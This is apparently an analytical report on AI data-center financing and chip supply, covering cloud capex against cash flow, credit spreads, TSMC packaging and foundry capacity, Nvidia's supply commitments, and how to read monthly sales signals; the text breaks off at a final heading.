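The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in late October 2026 that Alphabet and Meta already had negative free cash flow. The four largest companies' capex grew by 84% over the year to the third quarter, faster than Epoch AI's trend. Combined capex therefore probably overtook combined operating cash flow roughly on schedule, unless operating cash flow also grew much faster than before.

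A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a server upfront but spreads the cost over the server's life when it calculates profit. Epoch AI notes that all five companies remain profitable, and that its projection does not consider how new data centers might raise future cash flow. But someone who watched only profits could miss the pressure on a company's cash for several years.

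Once capex exceeds operating cash flow, it depends on what investors will provide. A company that has used up its spare cash and cannot borrow or sell shares can raise capex only as fast as its operating cash flow grows. At 23% growth, the four companies' planned spending of about $730 billion in 2026 would become about $900 billion in 2027. That is close to the lower bank forecasts and would be a sharp slowdown even if demand for AI stayed strong.

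### Bonds and shares

Investors were still providing plenty of money in autumn 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. That equals about 40% of the four companies' planned capex, although companies also borrow for other reasons. In October, Radar Digital reported that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a record share offering, about two-thirds of its planned capex for 2026.

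A large offering is an ambiguous signal. It means a company needs outside money, but if the offering succeeds, the company can keep building. A failed offering, or one that succeeded only at a much higher interest rate, would be a clearer warning.

In its November Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part could spread more easily. It also considered share prices stretched on some measures. The warning is about how severe a downturn might be and is weak evidence about when one might start.

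Credit spreads, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a government, are better for timing because bond prices change daily. Using the spread instead of the full interest rate helps separate worries about one company from a general rise in rates, such as the Federal Reserve's increase in September.

Some of CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded around 18%, compared with about 5% for similar US government bonds, according to Prior. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, the 13-percentage-point spread would compensate them for a default risk of roughly 20% a year. Lenders probably expect a lower risk than that, because they also want extra return for bearing uncertainty. Borrowing on those terms would be very expensive, and CoreWeave raised $3 billion by selling shares instead.

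### The neocloud forecast cut

Neoclouds are more exposed to credit conditions than hyperscalers because they have no large older business to provide cash. Prior points out that they often borrow to buy chips before they have customers. A neocloud that cannot borrow may therefore have to cut its orders right away. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) describes companies with record revenue growth that spend far more cash than they bring in.

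In December, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%. CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the forecast fell from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. Spending would still rise, but growth would slow from about 40% in 2027 to a high single-digit rate in 2028, and orders would be below earlier plans.

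Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts blamed worse financing and problems with permits and infrastructure, and Prior adds that they did not see weaker customer demand. Andrew Feldman, who runs Cerebras, also called capital the biggest bottleneck. He described long waits for turbines and electrical equipment, and data center projects in Wyoming that fly in electricians from Denver.

The cut averages about $129 billion a year, equal to 18% of the four largest companies' planned capex for 2026. Chip orders might fall by less, because chips are scarce and hyperscalers could buy the chips that neoclouds don't. But Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%, so it does not seem to expect hyperscalers to fill the whole gap.

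A credit squeeze at neoclouds could also affect the labs. Gibson reports that in 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds. Anthropic has warned that capacity could arrive late or not at all if its suppliers cannot get financing. If Anthropic's commitments fell, an outsider would need to check whether Anthropic had wanted less compute or its suppliers had failed to provide it.

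### What revenue would pay for the buildout?

Financing can delay a reckoning, but eventually AI has to earn enough to pay for its data centers. A simple version of the payback condition is:

*R* ≥ *K*/*L* + *O* + *rK*

*R* is yearly revenue, *K* is the capital spent, *L* is how many years the assets last, *O* is yearly running costs such as power and staff, and *r* is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require.

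Asset life matters a great deal, and nobody yet knows how long today's AI chips will be worth running. Suppose a company spends $100 billion, $65 billion of it on servers and networking and $35 billion on buildings that last 25 years, and then pays $10 billion a year in running costs. The equipment share and building life are close to figures from Alphabet and Microsoft, but the running costs are made up for this example.

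| Life of the equipment | Yearly cost of wear on all assets | Revenue needed at a 10% return | Revenue needed at an 18% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $23.1bn | $43.1bn | $51.1bn |
| 4 years | $17.7bn | $37.7bn | $45.7bn |
| 6 years | $12.2bn | $32.2bn | $40.2bn |
| 8 years | $9.5bn | $29.5bn | $37.5bn |

If equipment lasts three years instead of six, the company needs about a third more revenue. A neocloud paying 18% needs more revenue with six-year equipment than a hyperscaler paying 10% needs with four-year equipment. The formula somewhat overstates the revenue needed because it includes the full return every year, even after the company has recovered part of its money.

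Capex of $730 billion would require about $235 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasts six years and the return is 10%, or about $315 billion if the equipment lasts three years. By the estimate mentioned earlier, the whole generative AI market is worth almost $200 billion a year. These requirements cover only 2026's spending, and each further year of spending adds to them until old equipment is retired.

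The comparison is too harsh, because some of that capex is unrelated to AI and because AI can raise advertising revenue without anyone counting the gain as AI sales. But Anthropic also has to cover research and salaries from each dollar a customer pays it, so less than a dollar reaches the owner of the data center.

Signed contracts cover a small part of the requirement. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year when spread evenly over the contract terms. That would support about $106 billion of capex in the six-year, 10% case, less than a fifth of what those three companies planned to spend in 2026.

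## Reading packaging, memory and chip-supply reservations

A cloud company cannot buy an AI chip unless a chip designer has booked the packaging and memory that go into it. Nvidia and its competitors book much of this a year or more ahead, so if they expect less demand, reservations should fall before chip sales or capital spending do. But TSMC and the memory makers do not publish what each customer has reserved, so outsiders rely on trade reports, bank estimates and Nvidia's accounts.

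### How reservations work

A chip designer first tells its suppliers how many wafers, packages and memory stacks it expects to need. When capacity is short, the suppliers decide how much each customer will get. The designer then signs purchase commitments, sometimes pays part of the price early, and places firm orders closer to production.

A "reservation" can be anything from a forecast to a binding obligation to pay. According to Nvidia's filings, some of its agreements let it cancel, reschedule or adjust purchases until it places firm orders, though it may have to cover costs incurred up to that point. When the press reports that a company has "booked" capacity, it seldom specifies which stage the booking has reached.

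Prepayments make a booking firmer, because a customer that has paid has more to lose by leaving than one that has only submitted a forecast, but they were small in 2025. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a set of notes on the company's filing, lists $3.5 billion prepaid for supply and capacity, equal to 7% of Nvidia's $50.3 billion of supply commitments. Memory buyers may have gone further since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that major customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three HBM makers, and for the lithography machines to equip them.

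Booking early has been an advantage. According to TrendForce findings published by the electronics news site I-Connect007, Nvidia was among the first to notice that capacity was tightening, and it secured large volumes of wafers, packaging, HBM, circuit boards and substrates. Google and others secured some components late, and the resulting shortages limited their growth. By August 2026, Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* described supplies to meet demand "for the next several years".

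Packaging happens much later than the booking. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so a report that TSMC's packaging lines are full this month gives only about two months' notice of chip sales. A report about next year's bookings could give a year's notice.

### Capacity estimates for 2026 to 2028

TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses year-end estimates from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Such estimates often come from equipment makers, who hear about TSMC's plans because they have to prepare for them. Banks estimate how much capacity each customer will get. Executives usually speak in general terms. In July 2026, for example, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp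 expansion*).

Several articles may repeat a single report. On July 10, 2026, three articles gave a figure of at least 200,000 wafers a month for TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027: DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). All three go back to DIGITIMES, so they should count as one source. Chen attributes the figure to "market chatter".

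The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 with Eastmoney's for 2026 and 2027. The 2028 figure is the least reliable. It comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news article. Growth rates use the midpoint of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Added during the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 23,000 | 159% |
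| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 32,500 | 87% |
| 2026 | about 130,000 | 60,000 | 86% |
| 2027 | about 200,000 | 70,000 | 54% |
| 2028 | about 260,000 | 60,000 | 30% |

Eastmoney calls 200,000 wafers a month a low estimate for 2027 and reports that optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000. If the optimists are right, TSMC would reach AsiaAI.FYI's 2028 figure a year early and might add little in 2028. TrendForce's forecast is closer to 200,000. It expects TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, which would mean about 208,000 if the starting point is 130,000.

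The revisions have been upward so far. TSMC planned for 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, according to Eastmoney, and the figure then rose above 130,000. A cut to the 2027 target would be a more useful warning than the slower percentage growth in the table, which is partly due to a larger starting point.

TSMC can still change its plans for 2027. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so TSMC must order machines for the end of 2027 by about March to May 2027. In July 2026 it had not decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers, who were worried about price cuts and late deliveries. Weak orders at one of these companies could therefore mean that TSMC was still deciding or had chosen a competitor.

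### From packaging wafers to chips

The number of chips that TSMC can package in a year is:

*Chips per year* = 12 × *average wafers per month* × *good packages per wafer*

The number of chips per wafer depends on the size of the package. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer of CoWoS-L, the version Nvidia uses for its Blackwell chips, costs $17,000. Epoch's cost breakdown for the B200, a Blackwell chip, implies a little over $1,000 per chip for packaging, or about 16 chips per wafer.

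The dimensions support this estimate. A B200 has two logic dies of roughly 800 square millimeters each and eight HBM stacks of 11 by 11 millimeters. With small gaps, they fit on a rectangle of about 50 by 55 millimeters. A 300-millimeter wafer with a 3-millimeter unusable edge has room for 17 of these rectangles. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts the success rate above 98%, so few of them fail.

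TSMC reaches 130,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026. At 16 B200-sized chips per wafer, that rate would be enough for about 25 million chips a year. If capacity rises steadily, it averages 100,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for about 19 million chips, and 165,000 in 2027, enough for about 32 million.

These are upper limits, because some wafers go to other products and some capacity may stand idle. Chip packages are also getting larger. If only 12 fitted on a wafer in 2027, that year's capacity would be about 24 million chips, an increase of 24% instead of 65%. But each larger package would hold more silicon, so the number of packaging wafers is probably a better guide to computing power than the number of chips.

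The planned 65% increase in average packaging capacity suggests that TSMC expects strong demand in 2027. The increase is close to TrendForce's forecast of 60% growth in cloud capital spending and far above UBS's 25%. If UBS is right, TSMC may cut its expansion or end up with idle packaging lines, unless spending grows more slowly because chips or memory get cheaper.

### Who gets the capacity

Epoch AI's estimates show how much Nvidia's position grew in 2025:

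| | Nvidia's share in 2024 | Nvidia's share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 53% | 59% |
| HBM, by value | 46% | 69% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 5% | 7% |

Nvidia's share of HBM grew fastest because its newer chips contain much more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, a B200 has 192 and an H100 has 80. US export controls also removed most Chinese buyers from the market.

Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging may fall in 2027. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS as demand for processors that run AI agents increases. Nvidia could still get more chips if total capacity grows enough. For example, if its share fell from 60% of 100,000 wafers a month to 50% of 165,000, it would receive 38% more wafers.

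Capacity can also move between customers while the total stays the same. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) reported that TSMC was adjusting its allocations as large customers changed their orders, and that Amazon's chip unit was getting more capacity for advanced logic. A report that one designer has lost capacity is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown unless the capacity goes unused.

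### Which component limits chip output

The scarcest component limits chip output. Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM for the rest of 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of the supply of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% as TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025.

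Advanced logic was less of a constraint because AI chip designers could outbid phone and computer makers for it, while extra HBM or packaging required new production lines.

In late 2026, all three components are scarce. Chen's September report describes shortages of packaging and of TSMC's two most advanced logic processes, 3nm and 2nm. Many AI chips are moving to 3nm before phone and computer chips have moved on to 2nm, so both need the same factories. TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly by 2027, partly because Amkor, SPIL and other companies are taking orders TSMC cannot fill.

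Memory is probably still the tightest of the three. Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027, and Nvidia's recent purchase commitments have gone mainly to memory. AsiaAI.FYI lists a report that Samsung has committed 70% of its memory capacity until 2031. New HBM supply may support fewer additional chips than it seems to, because a B300 uses 50% more memory than the B200 it replaces.

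A shortage of one component can reduce orders for another. Suppose a designer has booked packaging for 10 million chips but can get HBM for only 8 million. It might give up a fifth of its packaging booking even though its customers would buy all 10 million chips. An analyst should therefore check whether memory or logic supply is limiting production before treating a packaging cut as a sign of weak demand.

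Packaging prices are another way to check demand. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a TrendForce report that TSMC might raise packaging prices by up to 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed. The increase would add a little over $200 to the cost of a B200, which sells for about $32,000, so it would hardly discourage buyers. TSMC would have trouble charging more if customers were giving up capacity, so a confirmed increase would be evidence of continued shortage.

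### False alarms in 2025

In January 2025, analysts and Taiwanese media reported that Nvidia was cutting its orders for CoWoS-S, the version of CoWoS that joins chips on a single large piece of silicon. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the company needed more capacity in total and was moving to CoWoS-L, which connects chips through small silicon bridges and allows larger packages.

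Later data supported Huang's explanation. Epoch AI cites reports that CoWoS-S stocks built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained scarce. Its capacity and share estimates imply that Nvidia used roughly 170,000 packaging wafers in 2024 and 380,000 in 2025. The cuts may have been real, but they affected CoWoS-S, which Nvidia was replacing.

Reports in August 2025 that orders for packaging equipment were slowing are harder to dismiss. Equipment orders can fall while packaging capacity is still growing, just as chip purchases can fall while installed compute grows. TSMC added about 32,500 wafers a month of packaging capacity in 2025. The low end of Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2026 is 90,000 wafers a month, which would have required adding only about 20,000 more. In that case, equipment purchases would have fallen by more than a third while packaging capacity grew by 29%.

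TSMC then raised its plans. DIGITIMES reports that in early 2026 it gave suppliers a much larger forecast of its equipment needs for 2027, and by July the expected capacity for the end of 2026 had passed 130,000. A prediction of falling chip output based on the August reports would have been wrong, though the reports may still have described equipment orders correctly at the time.

HBM sales gave a similar false signal. Epoch AI estimates that the world market shrank from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, a drop of 13%. But Samsung had shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December alone, before US export controls tightened. Without those shipments, the market would have grown from $6.1 billion to $6.5 billion. Quarterly sales reached $11.2 billion by the end of 2025.

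In all three cases, a longer series or a broader total would have helped. An analyst could have combined CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L, compared equipment orders with planned additions to capacity, and separated Chinese buyers from the rest of the HBM market. But most of that information was unavailable or uncertain when the reports came out, so the sensible response would have been to wait for another quarter of data.

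### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia's accounts measure reservations more dependably than the trade press does. Every quarter the company discloses how much it has promised to pay for supplies and manufacturing capacity. The total rose almost eightfold in the year to October 2026.

Like the cloud companies' contract backlogs, outstanding commitments rise with new commitments and fall with deliveries. Adding deliveries to the quarterly increase therefore gives a rough figure for new commitments. The table uses Nvidia's cost of sales as a substitute for deliveries.

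| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Cost of sales | Rough new commitments | Commitments divided by quarterly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3bn | $15.2bn | | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2bn | $17.0bn | $62bn | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | $119bn | about $20bn | $44bn | 6 |
| July 2026 | $279bn | $24bn | $184bn | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390bn | $29bn | $140bn | 13.4 |

Fortune (2026) gives the commitments for the first two quarters, the CFO commentary gives those for the next two, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the last. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* gives the first cost figure, and the others follow from the company's revenue and profit margins. April's cost is an estimate based on Nvidia's forecast of $78 billion in revenue.

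New commitments fell by about a quarter between July and October, although the total outstanding reached a record. This is weak evidence of caution, because July's figure was exceptionally high and October's was still more than three times April's. Two or three more declines would be a stronger warning. The total would stop growing if new commitments dropped to about $29 billion a quarter, the rate at which suppliers were delivering.

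The total also shows how much growth Nvidia is counting on. $390 billion would cover more than three years of purchases at October's level, but a little under two years if purchases grew by 70% a year. Nvidia told investors in August that it expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the financial year ending in January 2028, according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Nvidia raised the forecast in November.

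Higher memory prices inflate these commitments, as they do capital spending. Most of July's increase was for memory, so the quantity Nvidia reserved probably rose less than the dollar amount. Headlines can also mix totals. Shilov's $540 billion figure includes commitments to customers, while only the $390 billion measures reserved supplies.

### When commitments become a liability

Rising supply commitments show what Nvidia expects to sell. Nvidia has to sign them before it knows how much its customers will buy, so commitments could reach a record just as demand starts to fall.

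A chip designer also has good reason to reserve more than it expects to need. Epoch AI estimates an 80% gross margin for the B200, and at that margin a missed sale would cost Nvidia four times as much as being left with a worthless chip. A company with that margin would maximize its expected profit by preparing for demand at the 80th percentile, a level it expects demand to exceed only one time in five.

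The calculation is simplified, since Nvidia may be able to sell a spare chip later and a customer who can't get one right away may wait. But it helps explain why suppliers' commitments can exceed final customers' commitments even when everyone plans sensibly. Anthropic, for example, has described planning its compute commitments around the 10th percentile.

If customers withdraw, Nvidia still has to pay for what it has ordered. In April 2025, the US government began requiring licenses to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for excess inventory and purchase obligations. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement stranded 600,000 to 700,000 finished chips.

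A general fall in demand would be much more expensive. If a tenth of the $390 billion became worthless, Nvidia would lose $39 billion, about half of its record $77.5 billion operating profit in the quarter to October. Nvidia could survive that, but it would probably cut its orders sharply while it used up its inventory. It might also lower its prices, and cloud companies could then buy more computing power for less money.

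Such a problem would probably show up in inventory sooner than in total commitments. Nvidia's inventory grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $25.8 billion in April and $31.6 billion in July. That 48% increase over six months was roughly in line with sales, as quarterly cost of sales rose 41%.

Unfinished chips may mean that Nvidia is preparing for higher sales, while a buildup of finished ones suggests it has trouble selling them. Finished goods made up $8.8 billion of Nvidia's inventory in January. Epoch AI attributes about $2.5 billion of this to H200 chips that Nvidia reportedly hoped to sell in China once exports were approved, so finished stock can also pile up for reasons unrelated to AI demand.

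### Double ordering and the bullwhip effect

Shortages can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose three cloud companies each need 50 chips, but the supplier has only 100 and divides them in proportion to orders.

| | Total needed | Total ordered | Supply | Chips each company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone orders honestly | 150 | 150 | 100 | 33 |
| One company doubles its order | 150 | 200 | 100 | 50 for that company, 25 for the others |
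| Everyone doubles their order | 150 | 300 | 100 | 33 |
| Supply catches up | 150 | 150 | 150 | 50 |

Each company gains by doubling its order, but if they all do, none gets more chips. The supplier now sees demand for 300 and may build far too much capacity. Once it can supply 150, the companies no longer need to exaggerate, so they cut their orders by half even though they need as many chips as before.

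*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) identifies this behavior as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than final sales and the swings grow at each step back along the supply chain. The other causes are companies reading too much into recent sales, placing orders in large batches, and stocking up when prices are low.

Overreaction to recent sales can cause large swings even if nobody exaggerates. Imagine a chip designer that keeps supply commitments equal to four quarters of its latest sales, with both measured at cost:

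| Quarter | Sales | Commitments it wants | New commitments it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 440 | 150 |
| 3 | 110 | 440 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 60 |

In quarter 2, sales rise by 10% and new commitments by 50%, because the designer replaces what it has sold and adds 40 to its reserves. In quarter 3, sales stay flat, but new commitments fall by 27%. When sales return to 100, suppliers receive orders for only 60. The memory makers might then cut their own equipment orders even more.

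Reservations are a sensitive indicator because they react strongly when growth slows. But they fall much further than final sales, so an analyst who took the size of the drop at face value would overestimate the slowdown. Cisco's inventory loss in 2001 followed a similar rush to secure scarce parts.

It is unclear how much double ordering there is in AI chips. Reports that Nvidia could meet only 70% of demand in August 2026 presumably measure demand by what customers requested. If customers had asked for 20% more than they needed, Nvidia could have met 84% of their real demand, and if they had asked for 43% more, there would have been no shortage.

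Large prepayments and firm contracts make double ordering less likely, because buyers have to pay even for chips they turn out not to need. Double ordering may be easier for memory buyers than for packaging customers, since three companies make HBM and a chip designer can approach all of them. TSMC's packaging is harder to replace, although some customers have started to look elsewhere.

Once supply improves, deliveries are the best test of why bookings are falling. If cloud companies keep accepting and using chips, they are probably cancelling duplicate orders. If customers postpone deliveries and Nvidia's finished inventory grows faster than its sales, weaker demand is the more likely explanation.

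## Reading foundry wafer and server data

Chip designers reserve foundry capacity based on what they expect to need, while foundry sales show how much they actually receive. TSMC reports its sales every month, well before cloud companies report their spending. But those sales also include phone and car chips, move with the exchange rate, and can keep rising after demand has started to fall.

### What TSMC publishes

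TSMC's monthly report gives only total sales, in New Taiwan dollars (NT$). Every quarter, the company also breaks down sales by process generation and product type, and forecasts the next quarter's sales. It also forecasts full-year sales growth and capital spending. It does not publish orders by customer or how much demand it could not meet.

TSMC reported revenue of US$46.7 billion for July to September 2026. Its 3nm process brought in 33% of wafer revenue, 5nm 28%, 7nm 10% and the new 2nm process 8%, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. High-performance computing (HPC) made up 68% of revenue and smartphones 21%, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the earnings call. HPC revenue grew 22% from the previous quarter and smartphone revenue 10%, so HPC accounted for about four-fifths of TSMC's growth. HPC revenue is only an upper limit on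 AI sales because the category also includes processors for ordinary computers.

Sales by process can be a misleading indicator of AI demand when AI chips move from one process to the next. TSMC counts Nvidia's Blackwell chips as 5nm, as heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains. The 5nm share of revenue fell from 37% to 28% in a year, but total revenue grew so much that 5nm sales probably rose by about 7%, while 3nm sales doubled. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3nm, as do the latest chips from Google and Amazon.

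TSMC's recent sales forecasts have been too low. Its third-quarter revenue exceeded the top of its forecast range of US$44.6–45.8 billion (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). In April, TSMC expected 2026 sales to grow by more than 30%. It raised that forecast to slightly more than 40% in July and about 44% in October. A cut to one of these forecasts would therefore be a stronger warning than a single weak month.

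### Estimating wafer orders

Analysts estimate TSMC's orders product by product:

*Wafers needed* = *chips planned* × *dies per chip* ÷ *working dies per wafer*

A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimeters. A million chips with two such dies each would need about 44,000 wafers if 70% of the dies work, and about 62,000 if only half do. Analysts add up the wafers for every product that uses a process and compare the total with their estimate of TSMC's capacity.

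In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues used a model of this kind to estimate that AI chips, together with the processors and network chips that support them, would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

Such estimates can differ widely. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of 2026's 3nm smartphone wafers, about 109,000, to AI would yield roughly 700,000 more Rubin chips. That is about 156,000 wafers per million chips, which seems high given that Rubin, like Blackwell, has two large dies. They may be including the other 3nm chips that each Rubin system needs, or assuming that few dies work. Outsiders have more reason to trust the trend in a model like this than its absolute numbers.

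### Cleaning the monthly figures

TSMC sells mostly in US dollars but reports monthly sales in New Taiwan dollars, so a weaker local currency raises reported growth. The effect was large between 2025 and 2026:

| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in NT$ | 990bn | 1,494bn |
| Growth on a year earlier in NT$ | 30% | 51% |
| Revenue in US$ | 33.1bn | 46.7bn |
| Growth on a year earlier in US$ | 41% | 41% |

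Growth seems to have sped up sharply in New Taiwan dollars but hardly changed in US dollars. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, also attributes the gap between the two growth rates for 2026 to currency movements. TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast of US$52.3–54.3 billion would be a real acceleration, because its midpoint is 58% above a year earlier in US dollars.

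An unusual month a year earlier can distort year-over-year growth even more. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) shows growth of 17.5% in April and 67.9% in June, but sales rose only 8% between those two months. Most of the difference arose because April 2025 was a strong month and June 2025 a weak one, as TSMC's *2025 Monthly Revenue* shows. Comparing quarterly totals removes much of this noise. Sales grew 35% year over year in the first quarter of 2026 and 36% in the second.

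Smartphone makers buy more chips in late summer and autumn, around the launch of new phones. If phone chip sales made up 21% of TSMC's total and fell by 30% after the season, total sales would fall by about 6% even if AI sales held steady. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most of this pattern, unless phone makers order earlier or later than usual.

Price increases are harder to remove from revenue growth because outsiders do not know what each customer pays. If TSMC charged 5% more for the same wafers, revenue growth of 41% would mean about 34% more output. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. If capacity grew by 5% to 9% in 2026, sales growth of 44% would mean TSMC earned about a third more per unit of capacity.

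Besides raising prices, TSMC ran its factories harder, sold more packaging and moved production to newer processes, whose wafers cost more but hold more computing power. Its sales growth therefore overstates the growth in the number of wafers, but not necessarily in computing power.

### October 2025 and October 2026

In October 2025, TSMC's sales grew 16.9%, the slowest rate since February 2024. Outlook Business's *TSMC’s Monthly Sales Growth Hits Lowest Since Feb 2024* presented this as a hint of falling AI demand. A year later, sales grew 59.7% to a record NT$586.9 billion.

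| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | NT$367.5bn | NT$586.9bn |
| Growth on the previous month | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Growth on a year earlier | 16.9% | 59.7% |
| The same, roughly, in US$ | 22% | 50% |
| Growth over three months, August to October | 27% | 56% |

Taiwan News reported that October 2025 was also a record month. Growth looked weak partly because it was measured against an unusually strong October 2024, when sales rose about 25% from September. The stronger local currency reduced growth by roughly another five percentage points.

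Other evidence pointed against a fall in demand. Outlook Business itself reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had just asked TSMC for more wafers, and that TSMC's C.C. Wei had called capacity very tight. Both men had an interest in sounding confident, but later sales supported them. TSMC had forecast sales of at most NT$1.03 trillion for the last quarter of 2025, and actual sales were NT$1.05 trillion. Sales growth stayed below 25% in November and December, then rose to 37% in January. Growth had slowed, but the conclusion that AI demand was falling was wrong.

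October 2026 was a strong month for TSMC, but not the sudden acceleration that the headline growth rate of 59.7% suggests. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) credits the record sales to new iPhones as well as AI. EconoTimes (2026), in *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion*, puts the month's sales at US$17.8 billion, about 50% more than Taiwan News's figure for October 2025. Measured over two years to avoid the unusual base in 2025, sales grew by about 37% a year to October and 43% a year to September.

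TSMC will publish November's sales around December 10, and the exchange rate will affect how they compare with its fourth-quarter forecast. The forecast assumed NT$31.8 per US dollar. At that rate, TSMC would need monthly sales averaging about NT$554 billion in November and December, 6% less than in October, to reach the midpoint. At about NT$33, the rate implied by EconoTimes' conversion, it would need about NT$585 billion. November sales of NT$560 billion could therefore be slightly above the average needed or about 4% below it.

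### When the factories are full

When demand exceeds capacity, TSMC's sales, like Nvidia's, mainly reflect supply. Here is an example in which customers want fewer wafers every year while TSMC opens new factories:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers customers want | 150 | 135 | 120 | 108 |
| Wafers TSMC can make | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Wafers sold | 100 | 110 | 120 | 108 |
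| Growth in demand | | –10% | –11% | –10% |
| Growth in sales | | 10% | 9% | –10% |

Sales reach a record in year 3, after demand has fallen for two years. In year 4 sales drop by 10%, and a sixth of TSMC's capacity is idle. An outsider would have seen no sign of this in the sales figures for years 2 and 3.

TSMC's 3nm lines seem to be in this position. Chiam and colleagues expected them to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some production steps to other factories to produce more wafers. TSMC had to build more cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chips are made, before it could add machines. The Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) also describes some 5nm and 3nm lines as at or near full capacity, though it was arguing against talk of a slowdown.

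Demand from phone and computer makers could also hide a drop in AI orders. Smartphone and computer chips used about 40% of 3nm output in 2026, and AI designers were outbidding them for the rest. If some AI designers cut their orders, others would probably take the wafers first. Phone and computer makers that were short of wafers could take what remained, so total sales might not change.

If the quarterly split by product showed the HPC share falling and the smartphone share rising while the factories stayed full, AI customers might be giving up wafers. One quarter would be weak evidence because phone sales rise every autumn, but a shift that lasted through the spring would be harder to attribute to seasonal demand.

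New factories will make TSMC's 2027 sales even harder to interpret. The company plans to start 3nm production at a new plant in Tainan in the first half of the year and at its second Arizona plant in the third quarter. It also expects to more than double its 2nm capacity. Sales could grow quickly for most of the year just because TSMC is filling orders it already has. On October 15, it said it had seen no sign of slowing demand and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. If that is right, demand could weaken somewhat without reducing sales. Prices for scarce chips may then be a better test of demand than sales volume.

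### TSMC's capital spending as a forecast

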